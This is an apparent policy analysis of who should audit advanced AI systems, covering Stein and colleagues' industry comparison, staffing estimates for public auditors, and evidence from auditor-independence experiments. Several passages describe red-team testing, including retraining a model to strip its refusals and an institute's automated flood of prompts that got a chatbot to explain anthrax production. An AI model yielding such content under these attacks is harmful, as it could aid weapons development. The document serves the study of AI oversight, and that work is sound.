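### Does the pattern hold up?

The comparison shows who audits each industry, but not whether the audits work. Stein and colleagues don't claim to have shown that criticality causes public involvement, and they acknowledge that politics and where expertise sat within government also shaped these regimes. Private accounting audits and FAA certification have both had serious failures, so a regime's existence is weak evidence that other industries should copy it.

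Two of the proxies make the finding partly circular. The researchers judged the cost of checking by how invasive the audit procedure is, and the sensitivity of information by official rules on access to it. Governments partly choose both when they set up an audit regime. A public body with legal powers can carry out more invasive inspections than a private firm, and a security-minded agency may restrict more documents. Public involvement could therefore have caused some of the high ratings.

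The researchers measured uncertainty partly by counting pages of standards, reasoning that riskier industries need more standards and probably have more undetected risks. But a long list of standards can also mean that engineers understand a risk well, and elsewhere in the study the researchers treat standardised testing as a reason to trust private auditors. Accounting gets a low uncertainty rating partly because the relevant ISO standards have only 106 pages, although American accounting rules mostly come from other bodies. The researchers didn't use page counts for financial securities, online platforms or AI.

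News search counts are an unreliable measure of public concern. The search for cybersecurity at nuclear plants returned 43 million results and the one for planes 11.8 million, while the one for the power grid returned only 50,000. Differences this large probably reflect the search terms more than what people worry about. The concentration figure for aircraft certification comes from the airline industry, even though the FAA certifies manufacturers' work.

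The published scores also contain arithmetic errors. Nuclear cybersecurity has four high and three medium ratings in the detailed tables, which average 18/7, or 2.57. The published 2.66 leaves out one of the medium ratings. The regime for rating financial securities should score 11/7, or 1.57, instead of 1.50. The count for online platforms includes only six factors. Correcting these errors would not change the order of the regimes much.

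The ratings that break the study's own cut-offs are a bigger problem:

- Radio devices have a concentration index of 557 and a low rating, when anything above 500 should be medium.
- Defence contractors have a high rating with an index of 176, and power grids a medium rating with an index of 211. Both should be low.
- Radio devices have about 5,000 pages of relevant standards but a low rating for uncertainty. Nuclear cybersecurity, with 2,150 pages, is medium.
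- Medical software is high for harm to outsiders, based on an accident with dangerous goods that has limited impact and a 1–5% likelihood. Online platforms have the same impact and likelihood and a low rating.

These ratings matter because the main finding depends on only five of the seven factors (the four parts of criticality plus market concentration). Nuclear cybersecurity and aircraft average 2.6 on those five, whether or not the ratings follow the cut-offs. As published, medical software, defence contractors and power grids all average 2.0, and radio devices 1.6. Correcting the four sets of ratings above raises radio devices to 2.0 and lowers medical software and defence contractors to 1.6. Radio devices, which private organisations audit, would then look more critical than medical software, where the public body takes part in every step.

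That result may be due to another mistake. In the main text, the researchers describe the information in radio-device audits as less sensitive, but in the appendix they rate it high. They cite export controls on avionics, in the same words they use for aircraft, so someone may have copied the entry by accident. A low rating would bring radio devices back down to 1.6, level with medical software. The evidence therefore supports separating nuclear plants and aircraft from the other industries, but not a reliable ranking within that second group.

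The range for AI is uncertain for a similar reason. Public concern about AI is rated high in the main text but medium in the appendix, where the rating is based on 6.5 million search results. A high rating would shift the range to between 1.86 and 3.0, the maximum possible score.

Individual regimes don't always fit the pattern either. The Food and Drug Administration is involved throughout audits of medical software, even though the industry is fragmented, with an index of 191, and the audits involve little secrecy. In the power grid, by contrast, the public body mostly sets standards, even though the risk register classes a national transmission failure as catastrophic and the information is sensitive. This may be because power companies gain from common technical rules. Stein and colleagues suggest that these companies share information and speed up standardisation out of commercial interest.

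With nine cases, it is also hard to separate the effect of criticality from that of the number of audits. The US has 55 operating nuclear plants and a huge variety of radio devices. Even if the two were equally dangerous, the government would find it much easier to inspect the plants.

### Other comparisons

In an earlier comparison, *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations*, Faveri and Auld (2023) studied regimes that give private auditors more of the work, covering biofuels and data privacy in the EU, and food safety and data privacy in Canada. They found the same tension between efficiency and quality, and they warn governments not to assume there will be enough competent auditors. Someone has to train auditors, check their skills and monitor the market.

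The Rana Plaza disaster shows how much depends on what an audit is designed to check. The building, which housed garment factories in Bangladesh, collapsed in 2013 and killed 1,134 workers. A private firm had audited a factory there against an industry code of conduct, but the code didn't cover whether the building was structurally sound. A more independent auditor using the same code could have missed the danger too. The nuclear industry's role in writing its own cybersecurity template therefore matters more than it first seems, which is why the NRC's power to reject a plan is important.

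More recent work supports a mixture of public and private auditing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear power and other high-risk industries. These lessons include building deep technical expertise inside the regulator, monitoring systems from development through use, and having private firms do additional auditing. The NRC works with its contractors in a similar way.

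Engineers in aviation and nuclear power treat safety as something that depends on the whole organisation as well as the product, so Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors need to examine an AI company's culture and management alongside its systems. The nine-regime comparison used one typical product or security audit from each industry, so it can't show who checks the rest of the organisation. None of these later works rescored the nine regimes or compared accident rates under public and private auditors, which would be a much better test of whether the pattern is worth following.

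## Applying the comparison to AI, with staff estimates

Stein and colleagues use the nine industries to derive a rule for choosing an auditor, and apply it separately to each kind of AI audit. The rule gives government a share of the most dangerous and secretive work, so they also estimate how many people an agency would need to do it.

### The three-step rule

The first step is to decide whether the audit is critical. If the risk is severe, poorly understood, expensive to check, or involves sensitive information, the auditor should be a public body or someone a public body appoints. The second step is to consider efficiency by looking for whoever already has the staff, skills and access, or could acquire them at reasonable cost. This depends mostly on how many audits are needed and how rare the skills are. Private firms can do the audits if there are many of them and they don't require sensitive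 information. The third step is to pick the type of auditor whose strengths fit these needs.

A white-box test might check whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The testers might retrain a copy of the model to remove its refusals, then spend weeks trying to get information about such weapons from it. The possible harm is catastrophic, experts disagree about which tests are convincing, the work is mostly manual, and a successful test produces dangerous text. The audit is critical on all four counts, which rules out an auditor chosen by the company.

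On efficiency, the skills are scarce because the test needs biologists as well as machine-learning engineers. But few companies train such models, so a public agency may be able to handle the tests. That leaves a public body, appointed experts, or both to run them. Stein and colleagues would also allow the developer's senior staff on the team. These staff know the model best but have the most to lose from a bad result, so it would be safer to let them help with the testing but not judge the result.

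In a review of the same company's risk management papers, the auditor reads its list of risks, its ratings of their likelihood and severity, its countermeasures and its emergency plan. Compliance auditors already do this in other industries, the methods are fairly standard, and the papers seldom contain anything that would endanger the public if leaked. Under the rule, the company can hire a private auditor, as long as a public body accredits auditors and penalises bad work.

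The amount of work differs just as much. In the appendix to their paper, Stein and colleagues estimate that one or two people need one to four weeks to gather the evidence on risk management, and one person needs another week or two to judge it. For the white-box test, they expect 10 to 100 people to work for a month.

The rule's weak point is its first step. Stein and colleagues rate harm and uncertainty for the AI industry as a whole, so only the cost of checking, the sensitivity of the information and the maturity of the methods differ between the two audits. Yet a careless review of risk management could also contribute to a disaster, for example if the auditor misses that nobody at the company has authority to stop a release. The rule has no weights or thresholds to settle such a case, and Stein and colleagues call the rule an idealised deduction from their case studies.

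### Who would do what

The table shows the allocation that Stein and colleagues recommend in the published text. They expect every type of auditor to help develop audits, and developers to help collect evidence in all cases.

| Audit | Developing | Collecting evidence | Judging evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | All types | Private auditors | Private auditors, under public oversight |
| Security | All types | Private auditors, except where a leak would harm the public | Private auditors, under public oversight, with the same exception |
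| Benchmarks and similar black-box tests | All types | Private auditors | Private auditors, under public oversight |
| Grey-box or white-box tests for critical risks | All types | Public body and appointed experts | Public body and appointed experts |
| Effects on users and society | All types | Not assigned in the text | Not assigned in the text |

The heading of the main recommendation calls for public involvement in "Gray- and Black-Box" evaluations, but the text below it and the abstract both say grey-box and white-box. The text must be right, since the next recommendation leaves many black-box tests to private firms.

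Studies of a model's wider effects don't clearly fit either recommendation. Auditors can often do them without seeing inside the model, using anonymised usage data or trials with volunteers. But Stein and colleagues describe the methods as unstandardised and costly, which under their first step is a reason for an independent auditor. Security audits are also hard to place, because the paper lists them among the unstandardised methods in one section and among the more standardised ones in another. The case for leaving them to the market is therefore weaker than it is for governance audits.

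Some tests also fall between the rows. Stein and colleagues want direct public involvement when a test concerns a critical risk, needs grey-box or white-box access *and* involves sensitive information, but some tests meet only two of these conditions. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a syndicated New York Times article, describes four experts at Britain's AI Security Institute getting a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. They asked it for the ingredients, and when it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts. An attack like that can work through the ordinary interface, but the answer is as dangerous as anything a white-box test would reveal. It would make more sense to assign tests by what they might expose than by the access they need.

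The access auditors need can also differ by step. To develop a benchmark, an auditor can practise on similar but not identical data. The people judging the evidence can start with reports and ask for deeper access if something looks wrong. Only the people collecting evidence in the hardest tests need grey-box or white-box access from the start, which limits how many people see the most sensitive material.

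### Estimating staff from other industries

Stein and colleagues estimate the agency's size from the top down. They divide the number of audit staff at each American agency in their comparison by its industry's revenue, then multiply by the revenue of the US generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024.

Agencies rarely publish the number of staff who work on audits, which makes much of the counting guesswork. For aircraft, the researchers started with 5,140 people in the Flight Standards division of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They assigned a third of them to a group of duties that includes certification and inspection, then removed a fifth of that group to exclude enforcement, leaving 1,370. They added 452 people from the division that certifies aircraft. The total of 1,822, divided by an estimated $63 billion in revenue from commercial aircraft, gives 28.92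 people per billion dollars.

The last column of the table shows what the same ratios would give for an AI industry four times as large.

| Industry | Audit staff counted | Revenue used | Staff per $1 billion | AI staff at $25 billion | AI staff at $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1,822 | $63 billion | 28.92 | 723 | 2,892 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | $185 billion | 6.54 | 164 | 654 |
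| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | $0.36 billion | 66.67 | 1,667 | 6,667 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 11 | $0.81 billion | 13.58 | 340 | 1,358 |

Stein and colleagues give the results as ranges, such as 600 to 900 for aviation, and conclude that a country like the US would need hundreds of public AI auditors if the risks and market concentration stay high. They keep this conclusion in the August 2025 revision, retitled *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations*.

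The highest figure, for nuclear power, is unreliable. Dividing 36 people by $0.36 billion gives 100 per billion dollars, not 66.67, which would raise the AI estimate to 2,500. But only 12 of the 36 people support the cybersecurity programme. The researchers assigned another 12 to checks on whether workers are fit for duty and 12 to mock attacks on the plants. Counting only the cybersecurity staff lowers the AI estimate to about 830. The $0.36 billion is also an estimate of American plants' cybersecurity spending, while the aviation figure is based on aircraft sales. Dividing the same staff by sales of nuclear electricity would give a far smaller ratio.

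The comparison doesn't clearly show that direct auditing takes more staff either. The direct auditors have more people in absolute numbers, with well over a thousand audit staff each at the FAA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), compared with 30 or fewer at most of the overseeing agencies. But when the researchers adjust for revenue, the power-grid agency, which mostly sets standards, has about twice as many staff as the FDA has medical device reviewers, who take part in every step.

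The bigger problem is that revenue is an unreliable measure of how much auditing is needed. The $25 billion is a 2024 figure for a growing industry, and the staff estimate rises in proportion to revenue. At $100 billion, the aviation ratio would give nearly 2,900 people. But if revenue quadruples because more customers are using the same few models, testing those models for biological weapons knowledge takes no more work than before. A price war could cut revenue while the models become more dangerous. A model that a company uses only internally may bring in no revenue but could still need an audit.

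Revenue is more relevant to audits that continue after a product is released, since more customers mean more incidents and more effects to study. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that industry size may not match the demand for audits and call their numbers a first, simplistic estimate. The top-down method shows at most that direct auditing in other industries takes more than a small team.

They also estimate that technical specialists make up 70–90% of the staff for aviation and medical devices, 40–60% for nuclear cybersecurity and 0–20% for ratings of financial securities. They infer that agencies need more specialists when they examine complex products themselves and can use more generalists when they supervise private auditors. Accounting and power grids are exceptions in their table, since the agencies leave most auditing to others but the specialist share is still 70–90%. The accounting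 figure comes from counting the types of job on a careers page, so it isn't strong evidence either way. Still, it fits the earlier point that an agency needs people who understand the subject to tell good private audits from bad ones.

### Estimating staff from the work

To estimate staff from the bottom up, starting with the tests, Stein and colleagues asked experts how many people each part of an audit takes for one new model or major update, such as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Of the eleven who replied, three worked at AI companies, three on regulators' audit teams, two at universities and three at nonprofits that audit AI.

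The experts gave figures for early 2024 and for one to three years later, on the assumption that the risks would prove serious. Four kinds of test dominate the later figures, each needing 10 to 100 people for a month:

- specialists in fields such as biology or chemistry question the model at length
- engineers draw out hidden abilities or harmful tendencies, with full access
- researchers study how people behave when they use the model
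- researchers study the effects on wider society, for example through simulations and pilot studies

In early 2024, studies of user behaviour took fewer than five people for a month, so the experts were predicting that audits would become much larger. The figure of 10 to 100 is more plausible if a test covers several dangers, since Stein and colleagues expect a single threat to need up to a dozen auditors.

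They don't add these numbers up into a yearly total, but it is easy to do:

staff = models per year × kinds of test × people per test × months per test ÷ 12

Suppose that six developers each release two major models a year, and that each model goes through four kinds of test. If each test takes 10 people a month, the agency needs 12 × 4 × 10 = 480 person-months a year, or 40 full-time staff. If each test takes 100 people, it needs 400. Judging the evidence and managing the project would add 5 to 25 more, for a total of 45 to 425. This range is probably too wide, because it assumes that every test needs 10 people or that every test needs 100.

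This estimate responds to things that change the auditors' workload:

| Scenario | Staff for the four kinds of test |
|---|---|
| 12 major models a year | 40–400 |
| Twice as many developers, so 24 models | 80–800 |
| 12 models plus 48 smaller updates, each taking a quarter of the work | 80–800 |
| 12 models, with automation saving three-quarters of the labour | 10–100 |
| 12 models, with the agency doing only the first two kinds of test | 20–200 |

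In the last scenario, the agency focuses on searching for dangerous abilities and behaviour, the work for which Stein and colleagues make the clearest case for direct public involvement. Others would have to study the effects on users and society.

Automation could make the biggest difference. The institute's anthrax test already used software to send prompts, and AI agents could take over more of the engineering. But judging the results would be harder to automate safely. If automation cut the testing staff to between 10 and 100 and left judging and management unchanged, the share of work spent on those two tasks would rise from roughly 6–11% to 20–33%. Tests may also get longer as models improve. In a summer 2026 job advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, the AI Security Institute describes models that can work independently for days. Its staff keep building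 more realistic practice networks to test them on.

The formula leaves out two reasons an agency would need more people. Its staff also have to invent tests, train and take holidays, so if they spend half their time testing, the totals double. And developers don't space their releases evenly. Testing one model in a month takes 40 to 400 people, and two launches in the same month would take twice as many. The yearly average doesn't show these peaks, which matter a lot when a developer gives outsiders a week for testing.

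The two methods' estimates overlap in the hundreds of staff, but this is only weak confirmation because both ranges are very wide and the methods measure somewhat different things. The bottom-up method is more useful because an agency can replace each guess with figures from its own records after a few audits.

### How large today's testing bodies are

Britain's AI Security Institute calls itself the largest and best-funded team of its kind. The Star put its size at roughly 100 employees in May 2026, while the institute reports more than 100 technical staff, plus people in policy, strategy and operations. That is towards the lower end of the bottom-up range, and many of its staff also do research and advise other parts of government. If half of the technical staff were testing at any time, the institute could just about cover 12 models a year at the experts' lowest figures.

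The institute has £360 million (about $480 million) of government backing, according to The Star. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). At an assumed cost of £200,000 per person a year, the new money would pay for 150 people for four years if the institute spent it all on staff. But the institute also has to pay for computing power, which neither staffing method includes.

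CAISI, its American counterpart, has far less funding. The Star reports that it was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. Even if CAISI spent all of it on staff, it could employ only 40 people at $250,000 each. That is the low end of the bottom-up range and a small fraction of the hundreds that Stein and colleagues recommend for the US, which has the most leading developers.

Stein and colleagues also expect the EU to need hundreds of public auditors. The job would fall mainly to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces EU rules for general-purpose models. In one hiring campaign for a comparable task, enforcing the rules for large online platforms, the Commission sought only 40 specialists and 10 assistants. Stein and colleagues estimate that just a fifth or so were technical.

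Even with enough money, governments have to compete for a small number of people. The British institute's advert lists salaries from £65,000 to £145,000, but the institute can only reach the upper figure by adding a technical allowance of about £70,000 to a civil service base of about £75,000. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports that 110 people there cost the company £258 million, mostly in salaries and share awards. The average per person is about 14 times what the institute pays for someone on its top advertised salary, including the pension contribution. The OpenAI average includes shares whose value can swing widely, and a few senior people may raise it, but the gap is far too large for a bigger allowance to close.

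The Star reports that many of the institute's staff have turned down multimillion-dollar offers to do what some call a "tour of duty". This shows that a public agency can attract good people with interesting work, early access to models and a sense of purpose. It is harder to know how many more would accept the same terms, or how long they would stay.

Applicants for the advertised job also complete a take-home exercise and four interviews. They then go through security vetting, for which they should normally have lived in Britain for five years. Some of this is unavoidable for people who will handle dangerous information, but the process makes it hard to add staff quickly.

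Private auditors have trouble hiring too. METR had 35 staff in August 2026 and was offering up to $503,000 a year, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said that METR could raise the money it needed but was held back by a shortage of talent. This weakens the efficiency argument for private auditing, at least for now, because a market can grow faster than an agency only if there are qualified people to hire. If both draw on the same few hundred specialists, moving an audit from one to the other doesn't add capacity.

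### Ways to add capacity

A pool of accredited experts with contracts agreed in advance is best suited to peaks in demand. The agency could also complete their security checks beforehand. When two developers launch models in the same month, the agency would call in biologists or security engineers for a few weeks instead of employing them all year.

But the people who know these models best often work for the developers or hope to, so the agency would need to check for conflicts of interest before each assignment. Several governments may also list the same experts and call on them at the same time. To cope with changes in demand, Stein and colleagues also suggest keeping more permanent staff than the agency needs in a quiet month.

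*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a January 2025 memo from Oxford, proposes ways to increase the supply, including public testing tools, clear guidelines, accreditation, and help for outside evaluators in making arrangements with AI companies. Shared tools seem especially useful, because a team can reuse a tested package instead of spending its first weeks building one.

Secondments, in which an employer lends someone to the agency for a fixed period, are faster than permanent hiring. The AI Security Institute already mentions them in its job advert as a way to join. Intelligence agencies and national laboratories can lend people who already have clearance, and universities can lend specialists who don't want to leave academia. A secondee from an AI company brings the rarest knowledge but may expect to go back, so the agency shouldn't let that person judge the company or its competitors.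 Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. An agency could ask secondees to sell their shares too, although few engineers would do so for a one-year posting.

Industry fees could pay for a permanent increase in staff. Stein and colleagues recommend funding public institutes and outside auditors through a mix of public money and industry fees. The cost would be small for the industry. Four hundred staff at an assumed $300,000 each would cost $120 million a year, or about 0.5% of the $25 billion in 2024 revenue. If revenue were $100 billion, the share would be 0.12%.

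How the agency collects the money affects its independence. If it charged for each test and developers could go elsewhere, it would have the same reason to be lenient that a private auditor has. A compulsory annual levy avoids this, because the company pays the same amount whether it passes or fails. The American accounting oversight board is funded this way, through a support fee that the Securities and Exchange Commission approves along with the board's budget.

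Gifts are riskier than levies, because a company can stop giving. OpenAI and Anthropic are helping to provide up to £200 million in AI model credits for Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to HM Treasury. The credits need not compromise the lab, because its job is to detect biological threats, but an auditor that relied on such credits would depend on the companies it was testing.

A levy could be based on revenue, which is a fair measure of what each developer can afford. This would spare small companies a large bill for a single test. Because revenue is a poor guide to how many auditors the agency needs, the agency could set its budget from the number of models and tests it expects, then adjust the percentage each year to match.

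## Experiments on who appoints, pays and checks auditors

Paying auditors from a common fund removes one reason for them to please the company. The best evidence on whether this makes audits more accurate comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The experiment compared the existing audit system with one that combined central payment with three other reforms.

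### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996, Gujarat's high court required factories with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a certified private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution and sent the report to the plant and the state pollution control board. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

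The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions during 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
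- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the repeat reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided the result by the standard deviation of the repeat readings. They averaged these gaps separately for water and air, then averaged the two results. A score of zero meant the readings matched on average. Because high and low errors can cancel out, the score detects consistent under-reporting better than carelessness.

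Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges re-check some plants that were still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let them compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check readings of airborne particles just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
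| Extra compliant readings in auditors' reports, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particle limit, while the re-checks found that 59% of plants exceeded it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants, but the remaining cluster of readings just below the limit shows that some false reporting continued.

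The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, mainly because water pollution fell. In one common measure of water pollution, 0.13 standard deviations is almost 27 milligrams per litre, and the legal limit is 30. The pollution estimate is less secure than the one for false reports because it depends partly on a few plants with very high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues believe those readings are genuine, since the same plants had polluted heavily before.

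Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the board rarely took severe action against plants that were only slightly over the limit, so they had little to fear from an honest auditor. The board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

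Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Which of the four changes mattered

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once. The sample was too small to test them separately.

The improvement under the new rules can't simply be due to better auditors joining the scheme, or to auditors having more money to spend on their work in general. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules.

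There is weaker evidence on two of the parts. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old rules, interrupting a downward trend. But the researchers introduced accuracy pay at all those plants at once, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the rise. Re-checks also seem to have had an effect of their own. Just after a surprise re-check at a plant under the old rules, auditors became more accurate at other such plants, presumably because they realised they could be re-checked again.

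There is only reasoning, not experimental evidence, on what random assignment and central payment each contribute. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform needs the others. If plants still choose their auditor, the auditor's wish to be rehired works against the re-checks. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work, even a randomly assigned auditor will cut corners. And if nobody checks, an auditor can keep a higher fee without doing better work, or pass some of it back to the plant. The argument is plausible, and if it is right, a government that copies only one part can't expect the 80% reduction.

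India may now be doing something similar. The Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued for the whole country, require auditors to be assigned to projects at random. But they leave fees to later guidelines, and the duties they list for the agency that oversees auditors include monitoring performance but don't mention repeat measurements. Other clauses still refer to audits that the project's owner assigns. Auditors may enter premises and collect samples only for work assigned by the government or one of its bodies, which is a sensible way to give private auditors some of a public inspector's powers. If an auditor's report conflicts with an official's, the official's is final. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in the allocation of authority and in transparency will weaken auditors' credibility.

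### Random auditors for Italian towns

Italy tried random assignment on a much larger scale. Until 2011, mayors chose the professional auditors who checked their towns' budgets. A reform that year replaced this with a random draw, which took effect in each town when its current auditor's three-year term expired, between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared towns that switched early with towns that had not yet switched.

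The draw left fewer auditors with close ties to the towns they audited. The share who lived in the town fell from 31% to less than 1%, and the share serving a second term fell from 57% to 1%. Towns' net budget surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mostly because they collected property tax on buildings that had previously gone untaxed, rather than because they raised rates or cut spending.

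Random assignment can replace experienced municipal auditors with newcomers. Almost 14,000 new auditors joined the list. They had as much general accounting experience as the old ones, but none had worked for a municipality. The new auditors accounted for most of the improvement in small towns, so the benefit of removing the old auditors' ties to the mayor evidently outweighed the loss of their experience. Larger towns, which could only draw experienced municipal auditors, also improved. However, Vannutelli found larger effects where auditors had more expertise. Independence and expertise both helped, so assigning auditors without regard to expertise could lose some of the gains.

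A second team studied the same reform and reached nearly the opposite result. Barone, Conti and colleagues, in *Auditors conflict of interest*, also used the staggered switch to random selection, but found that towns' reported finances got worse. The effect was concentrated in towns with low social capital, meaning little trust and civic involvement. In those towns, Barone and colleagues also found improvement on some indicators of fraud, based on how often each digit appears in the accounts. (Made-up numbers tend to have the wrong mix of digits.)

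Stricter auditing could raise or lower a municipality's surplus, because a mayor who faces a tougher auditor may collect more tax, but the auditor may also strike out flattering figures. In Gujarat, independent re-checks made it possible to tell a change in honesty from a change in pollution. Italy had no such measurement, so its experience is good evidence that random assignment changes auditors' behaviour but weaker evidence that it improves public finances. The reform was also partly reversed in 2019, when large municipalities won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

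### Who pays, and who comes back

Clothing and electronics brands that buy from factories abroad often have private firms audit the working conditions there. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Every factory had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare audits of the same factory under different auditors and payment arrangements.

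The average audit found 6.5 violations of rules on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit, and 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. They reported about one more violation for every seven additional training courses that the best-trained team member had taken. More experienced auditors also reported more violations, but each extra year made less difference. All-male teams reported fewer violations than all-female or mixed teams.

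An 8% difference is small next to the change in Gujarat. One possible reason is that the brands usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid had less control over the auditor than a plant in Gujarat that could choose its own. If so, who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays. The two studies differ in too many ways to prove this, but the possibility is a reason not to rely only on changing who pays.

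The auditing company assigned its staff by language, availability and the need for a qualified team leader, rather than at random. Short and colleagues found no sign that this biased their results. A bigger limitation is that nobody re-checked the factories. A returning auditor might report less because of a cosy relationship with the managers or a habit of looking for the same problems as last time. The researchers can't tell which, but either would be a reason to send someone new.

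### Inspecting the auditors

In company accounting, the audited company selects and pays its auditor, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditor's work. Studies of these inspections help show what a public body can achieve by checking auditors without appointing them.

The PCAOB is supposed to inspect every auditor of a company listed in the US, including auditors abroad, but some foreign governments have refused to let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors who were open to inspection with those who weren't. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might go out of business and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. The two groups had looked similar before inspections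 began, and the difference appeared whether or not the country had its own audit regulator.

The benefits also seem to extend to companies outside the PCAOB's reach. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies from 55 countries that weren't listed in the US but used auditors registered with the PCAOB. The auditors' first inspections improved these companies' audits, beyond any effect of the threat of inspection. Shroff (2015), in *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, also found that the foreign clients of inspected auditors had more reliable accounts, but found no evidence that this improvement by itself changed the companies' financing or investment.

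These studies all measure quality indirectly. A rise in warnings, for example, could mean that auditors found more real problems or that they became more cautious with inspectors watching. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* considers two other reasons why inspections might not work. The PCAOB doesn't select audits at random, so fixing the faults it finds may do little to improve the rest of an audit firm's work. Auditors may also resist fixing them, because more thorough audits cost clients more and lead to more bad verdicts, both of which make clients more likely to switch auditors. Random re-checks would deal with the first problem, and taking the choice of auditor away from the client would deal with the second.

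Supervision also depends on the supervisor staying strict. PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in 2023, 20% in 2024 and only 8% in 2025. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, puts the odds of the drop being due to chance at 1 in 14,000 and doubts that four firms improved so much at once. The Securities and Exchange Commission had meanwhile replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Kramer suspects that the board or the commission removed some of the inspectors' findings, but acknowledges that this is speculation, because the law keeps the process confidential. The deficiency rate alone doesn't show whether the audits got better or the inspections got weaker.

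### Applying this to AI audits

Central payment is the easiest of these tools to transfer to AI auditing because it requires neither a large pool of auditors nor agreement on the right answer to a test. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, and a compulsory levy would be one. But the fee has to cover the auditor's work, including any weeks spent searching for hidden abilities.

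Random assignment is harder for AI audits. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year and 34 in its second, all doing similar measurements. Qualified AI auditors are so scarce that, after excluding those with conflicts of interest, the agency might have only one or two to draw from.

The important feature in Gujarat may have been that the plant could not choose or dismiss its auditor, and a lottery isn't the only way to achieve that. A public body could instead appoint auditors for their expertise from the kind of pool that Stein and colleagues suggest, and the Italian results support selecting by expertise. This would give officials more discretion than a lottery would, so they should have to publish their reasons for each appointment. When several firms are equally qualified, the public body can still draw lots.

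Random re-checks are also weaker when each auditor does few audits. An audit team in Gujarat could take on up to 15 plants a year. If each audit has a 20% chance of a re-check, a team that does 15 audits has a 1 − 0.8¹⁵ chance of at least one re-check, or about 96%. For an AI auditor that does three audits a year, the chance is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. To raise that to 90%, the agency would have to re-check about 54% of audits. It could probably afford to repeat only part of a month-long adversarial test.

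Re-checks also need something to measure. AI audits are in one respect easier to re-check than pollution audits, because a developer can save the exact version of a model that the auditor tested, while a factory's emissions may change between visits. Repeating a benchmark on the saved model should give about the same score, so a re-check would expose an auditor who invented or misreported results. It wouldn't show that the benchmark was a good test of danger.

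When auditors search for unknown faults, a second team's check is informative mainly if it finds a fault that the first team missed. If neither team finds anything, both may have missed the same kinds of fault. Paying auditors for accuracy would be risky here because, without a known answer, it would reward them for agreeing with whoever checks them.

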